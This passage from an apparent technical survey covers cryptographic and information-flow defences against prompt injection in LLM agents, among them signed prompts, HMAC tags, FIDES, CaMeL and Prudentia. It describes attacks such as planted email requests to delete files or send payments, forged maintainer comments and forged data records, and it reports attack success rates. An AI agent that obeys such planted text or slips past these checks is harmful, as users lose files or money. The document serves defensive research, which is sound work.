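An agent that calls a remote tool over TLS already has this protection between its own software and the tool's server. Early proposals for signed prompts tried to extend it to the text the model reads, but a language model can't be relied on to do cryptographic calculations.

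*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) leaves the cryptographic calculations to software separate from the model. It considers an application that passes a user's query to a model and might change it on the way. The user signs the query with a digital signature, which works like a MAC except that the signer keeps a private key and others check the signature with a public one. A program called Shield verifies the signature, which confirms the user's exact words. A language model then judges whether the application's version still means the same, so how far the application may depart from those words depends on a model's judgment.

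*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) has the model do the checking. A program on the user's side replaces "delete", in any language or phrasing, with a six-letter nonsense word. The assistant's model issues the real deletion command only when its input contains that word. An email with a request to delete files contains an ordinary verb, so the model issues an invalid command.

None of Suo's unsigned attacks succeeded against ChatGPT-4 or a smaller retrained model. But the smaller model carried out only 87% of genuine direct requests and 73% of genuine requests in several languages.

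Suo's signature is a password. The same word authorises every deletion, whichever file is involved, and works for anyone who learns it. Six random letters would give about 28 effective bits, but an attacker may not need to guess them. The model must recognise the word and could repeat it, as Llama repeated its separators in all of Dorzhiev and Liu's trials. The test attacks did not try to obtain the word, so their zero success rate does not measure this risk.

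*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses real HMAC outputs, but for a different purpose. For every request, the application generates five tags. One marks the user's instruction, another marks the outside text, and the other three mark parts of the model's reply: its reasoning, its authorised answer to the user and its response to any other instruction. The application keeps only the part marked as the authorised answer.

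The application never recalculates a tag from the text it marks, so the tags work like the random separators in other defences. Software checks that the tags match exactly, but the model determines which answer goes between them. An attacker who can get the model to put the wrong answer there doesn't need to know the tag.

Wang and colleagues tested this with attacks tailored to the defence, using 100 examples of each of three tasks. None succeeded on GPT-3.5, but 26% to 34% succeeded on Llama 3 8B. On a separate set of simulated tool calls, no attacks succeeded on either model. The quality of ordinary answers, as rated by GPT-3.5 on a ten-point scale, fell from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama and from 7.9 to 6.9 on GPT-3.5.

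They also removed parts of the defence on GPT-3.5. Without the tags, 6% to 18% of the adapted attacks succeeded, compared with 34% to 56% without the instruction that told the model how to sort its answers. As in the tests of random separators, the wording given to the model mattered more than the secret string.

### Signed prompts and tool calls that software checks

Later designs rely more on software to decide. In *Encrypted Prompt* (2025), the user's device appends a protected list of permissions to each prompt. The model may propose any action, but the system rejects any call that exceeds those permissions. If the user has allowed only a photo search, a planted request to delete email fails even when the model obeys it.

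*A2AS* (2025) describes a way to check prompts before the model reads them. The agent's software calculates a hash from each prompt's origin, content and metadata, and developers can reject a prompt whose hash does not match. Anyone can calculate an ordinary hash of their own text, so the check stops an outsider only if the calculation includes a secret key. The hash in the published example has eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, below the 80-bit minimum that Krawczyk and colleagues recommended for a message authentication code.

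*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) combines authenticated prompts with a hash chain for the rest of the context. Each entry in the chain includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing or removing an old entry breaks every later link. Such a chain, like an agent's own log of its tool calls, would have no entry for the forged inspection in Choi and colleagues' coding attack, so software that checked the chain before merging the code could catch the forgery.

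Rajagopalan, who works for a security company, and Rao report that their system detected every attack in a representative set, with no false alarms. Its hash-chain check is exact, and persuasive text cannot change the result. The system also uses a language model to judge the meaning of some inputs. The test results are weaker evidence for that part, because adaptive attacks have broken several defences that did well against fixed attacks.

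AttestMCP, described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), protects calls between an agent and its MCP tools. At the start of a session, before the agent reads anything from outside, software fixes a table of permitted actions:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(s_i, t_j, a_k)\}$$

Each entry names a session, a tool and the arguments the agent may give it. The model cannot add entries. Software also attaches an HMAC tag to each call, covering the session, the tool and a hash of the arguments. Because HMAC uses a shared key, both ends of the call must have it.

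The tag stops someone on the network from changing a call after the agent has sent it. It doesn't help if planted text has already influenced the model, because the software will sign the resulting call like any other. The paper therefore treats the table as the main defence. The table would stop a transfer to a stranger if it allowed payments only to the user's landlord, but not if it allowed payments to any account.

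### An honest tool with a stranger's comment

In Choi and colleagues' attack on coding agents, a stranger's comment on a software project includes text that imitates a second comment, by the maintainer. If the agent's tool fetches the discussion, calculates a MAC over the complete result and sends both, the agent's software will check the MAC and find it correct.

The tag is correct because the tool did send exactly those characters. It identifies the tool that sent them but does not show who wrote them. A longer tag or a better-protected key would not help, because the attacker never had to forge a tag; the uncompromised tool generated a valid one for the attacker's text.

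Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draw the same distinction between an attacker in the middle of a channel and one who places material where the agent will look for it. The second attacker exploits the agent's trust in the source itself. Yang and colleagues still want to use cryptographic proof of origin to limit which tools an agent runs. Such proof is better suited to software than to prose. In their example, an AI travel agent reads a blog and installs a code library that the blog recommends. An agent that ran only libraries signed by approved publishers would refuse an unknown one, but it could not use a signature to check whether the blog's claim about a hotel discount was true.

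Authors could also sign their own comments. A program could check each signature against a list of approved keys before passing the comment to the model. This would work for a project whose maintainers all have keys, but few people sign product reviews or ordinary emails. A stranger can sign a comment with their own key, which proves who wrote it but gives the agent no reason to act on it.

A MAC can be more useful when it protects a statement about origin. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) applies this idea to tools that extract hidden content from files such as images. The system treats everything these tools produce as untrusted and uses an HMAC to bind that status to the output. The tools may extract the hidden text intact, but it cannot trigger a critical action. Because the defence does not have to recognise an attack, its designers do not have to anticipate every way of hiding one, as they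 would with a detector.

### Labels that follow the data

Data-flow tracking applies the same idea to everything an agent reads. The tool labels each value as it enters the system, while an email's sender and body are still in separate fields. In the simplest scheme, it labels the sender field T, for trusted, and the body U, for untrusted. A fake sender line inside the body is still part of the body, so it is labeled U however convincing it looks.

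Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that carries such labels through every step. If the agent calculates a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label combines the old ones:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The sign ⊔ means that combined data takes the more restrictive label, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The rule has to be cautious because nobody can tell exactly which words in a model's input influenced its output. If one untrusted email was in the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted.

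Before the agent calls a tool, a program outside the model compares the labels with a policy. The call goes ahead only if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{for every argument } i.$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, and $\ell_i$ is the label of argument *i*. The least trusted labels the policy allows are $\pi_f$ for the decision and $\pi_i$ for argument *i*. A payment tool might require T for both. An account number copied from the body of an email would then fail the check, even if the model treated it as coming from the user's landlord.

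Labels can also record who may read something. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The policy can then block an email that would send the summary to anyone else. The same rule could keep a session handle or a random separator out of a public reply, if the software labelled it as private.

These checks assume that tools label their data correctly. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's configuration and the user's messages as trusted, and later work on FIDES also assumes that the tools are sound. JFrog's attack on an MCP server would violate that assumption, because software that labelled the server's answers as trusted would have accepted the planted package name. Labels deal only with text that arrives through the right session.

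### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If one email makes the whole context untrusted, an agent that reads its user's mail can do very little afterwards. FIDES and CaMeL, a system published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, avoid this with two models. A planning model decides which tools to use without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model that cannot call tools reads that text. This arrangement comes from a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

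A request to pay the rent shows how this works in CaMeL:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the landlord's latest email, asks for the account number and makes a payment.
2. The software runs the program and stores the email in a variable. The planner knows the variable's name but not its contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number, which should inherit the label U.
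4. The software compares the label with the payment policy, then blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it.

Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the agent fetched the email. This order also limits what CaMeL can do when a user asks the agent to complete whatever tasks an email lists, because the planner cannot determine which tools those tasks require before the agent fetches the email.

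FIDES is more flexible because its planner may open a variable and read the contents, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts later actions. The planner can also query the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker might still cause the wrong answer, but a yes-or-no reply can't contain an instruction or an account number, so the policy can treat it as less dangerous than free text.

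With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore depended on enforcing the policies, not just on hiding text from the planner.

With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Better planners may therefore lose fewer tasks to strict policies. The tests used planted instructions, but not the forged records of agent data injection.

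### CaMeL against forged data

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues also tested CaMeL against their 108 forgeries in AgentDojo. With no added defence, 49.1% of the forgeries succeeded. They tested three modes and extended CaMeL's policies to cover untrusted data in the agent's final answer as well as in its tool calls.

| CaMeL mode | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Separates the two models but enforces no labels | 25.0% |
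| Normal | Also tracks values as the program copies and combines them | 23.1% |
| Strict | Also tracks choices that depend on untrusted values | 0% |

Separating the models halved the attack success rate. The remaining attacks worked because the quarantined model treated forged records as real and returned the attacker's values. The planner then used those values in an otherwise correct program.

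The normal mode should have caught this, but it stopped 83 attacks, only two more than having no policy at all. Choi and colleagues traced the failure to a bug, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software dropped the untrusted label, so the policy didn't block it. The comparison doesn't include a repaired version, so it's unclear whether the normal mode would be enough with working labels.

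The strict mode also tracks indirect influence. For example, a program might send a report only if an email contains the word "approved". The report contains nothing from the email, but whether it is sent depends on the email, so the strict mode labels that action as untrusted.

This mode also reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Many useful actions depend in some way on what the agent has read, and the strict mode blocks them whether or not an attacker is involved. Choi and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for large, loosely organised material such as web pages, where software cannot easily separate trusted parts from untrusted ones. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool, and a policy that leaves out a dangerous argument will let an attack through even if every label is correct.

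*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's tracking does not label an assignment that the program skips. For example, a program might start with a payment marked as safe and change the mark only if an email contains a warning. If the attacker leaves out the warning, the mark stays unchanged and never receives an untrusted label, although the email determined it. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write. The score of zero is strong evidence about the attacks in the test, but the tracking might still have gaps in programs with a different structure.

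### Reducing the cost

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons made data-flow tracking look more expensive than it is. Developers often require a person to approve every important action by an ordinary agent. The comparisons ignored those approvals for the undefended agent but counted an action that the policy blocked as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also developed FIDES, instead measure how many tasks an agent completes within a fixed number of approvals:

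$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR@0 is the task completion rate of an agent that works alone, and TCR@*k* with a large *k* is the rate for an agent whose user is always available. If Choi and colleagues also counted blocked actions as failures, their 36.5% is a TCR@0 figure, and an agent that could ask its user would complete more tasks.

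Kolluri and colleagues then built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Earlier planners were not given the policies and often tried actions that the software would block. Prudentia gives its planner each tool's policy and the current label of the planner's own context. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

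Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, an agent that reads it may need approval for each job. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can do all ten.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on WASP, a set of web tasks that do not require the agent to plan from untrusted text. The enforcement software was unchanged, so the gains came from better planning rather than weaker checks.

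The improvement is small compared with the 50-point loss in Choi and colleagues' test, though the two studies used different systems and settings. Prudentia appeared in February 2026, five months before the study of forged records. Prudentia's experiments tested normal tasks without attackers and assumed users would approve any blocked action that led to a completed task.

Endorsement could be a weak point against forged data. A user who endorses an email because they recognise the sender also endorses any fake record inside it. The software would then label the attacker's account number as trusted and allow the payment. Approving the payment itself takes more of the user's time, but lets them check the account number if the request shows it.

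Other researchers track less. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a system called Agent-Sentry concentrates on whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Under such a rule, an agent could quote a stranger's review in a summary but could not take a payment address from it. This should block fewer harmless actions than treating everything after the first untrusted sentence as suspect. But influence inside a model is hard to measure, and if the system misses it, a forged value gets through, as happened when CaMeL lost its labels.
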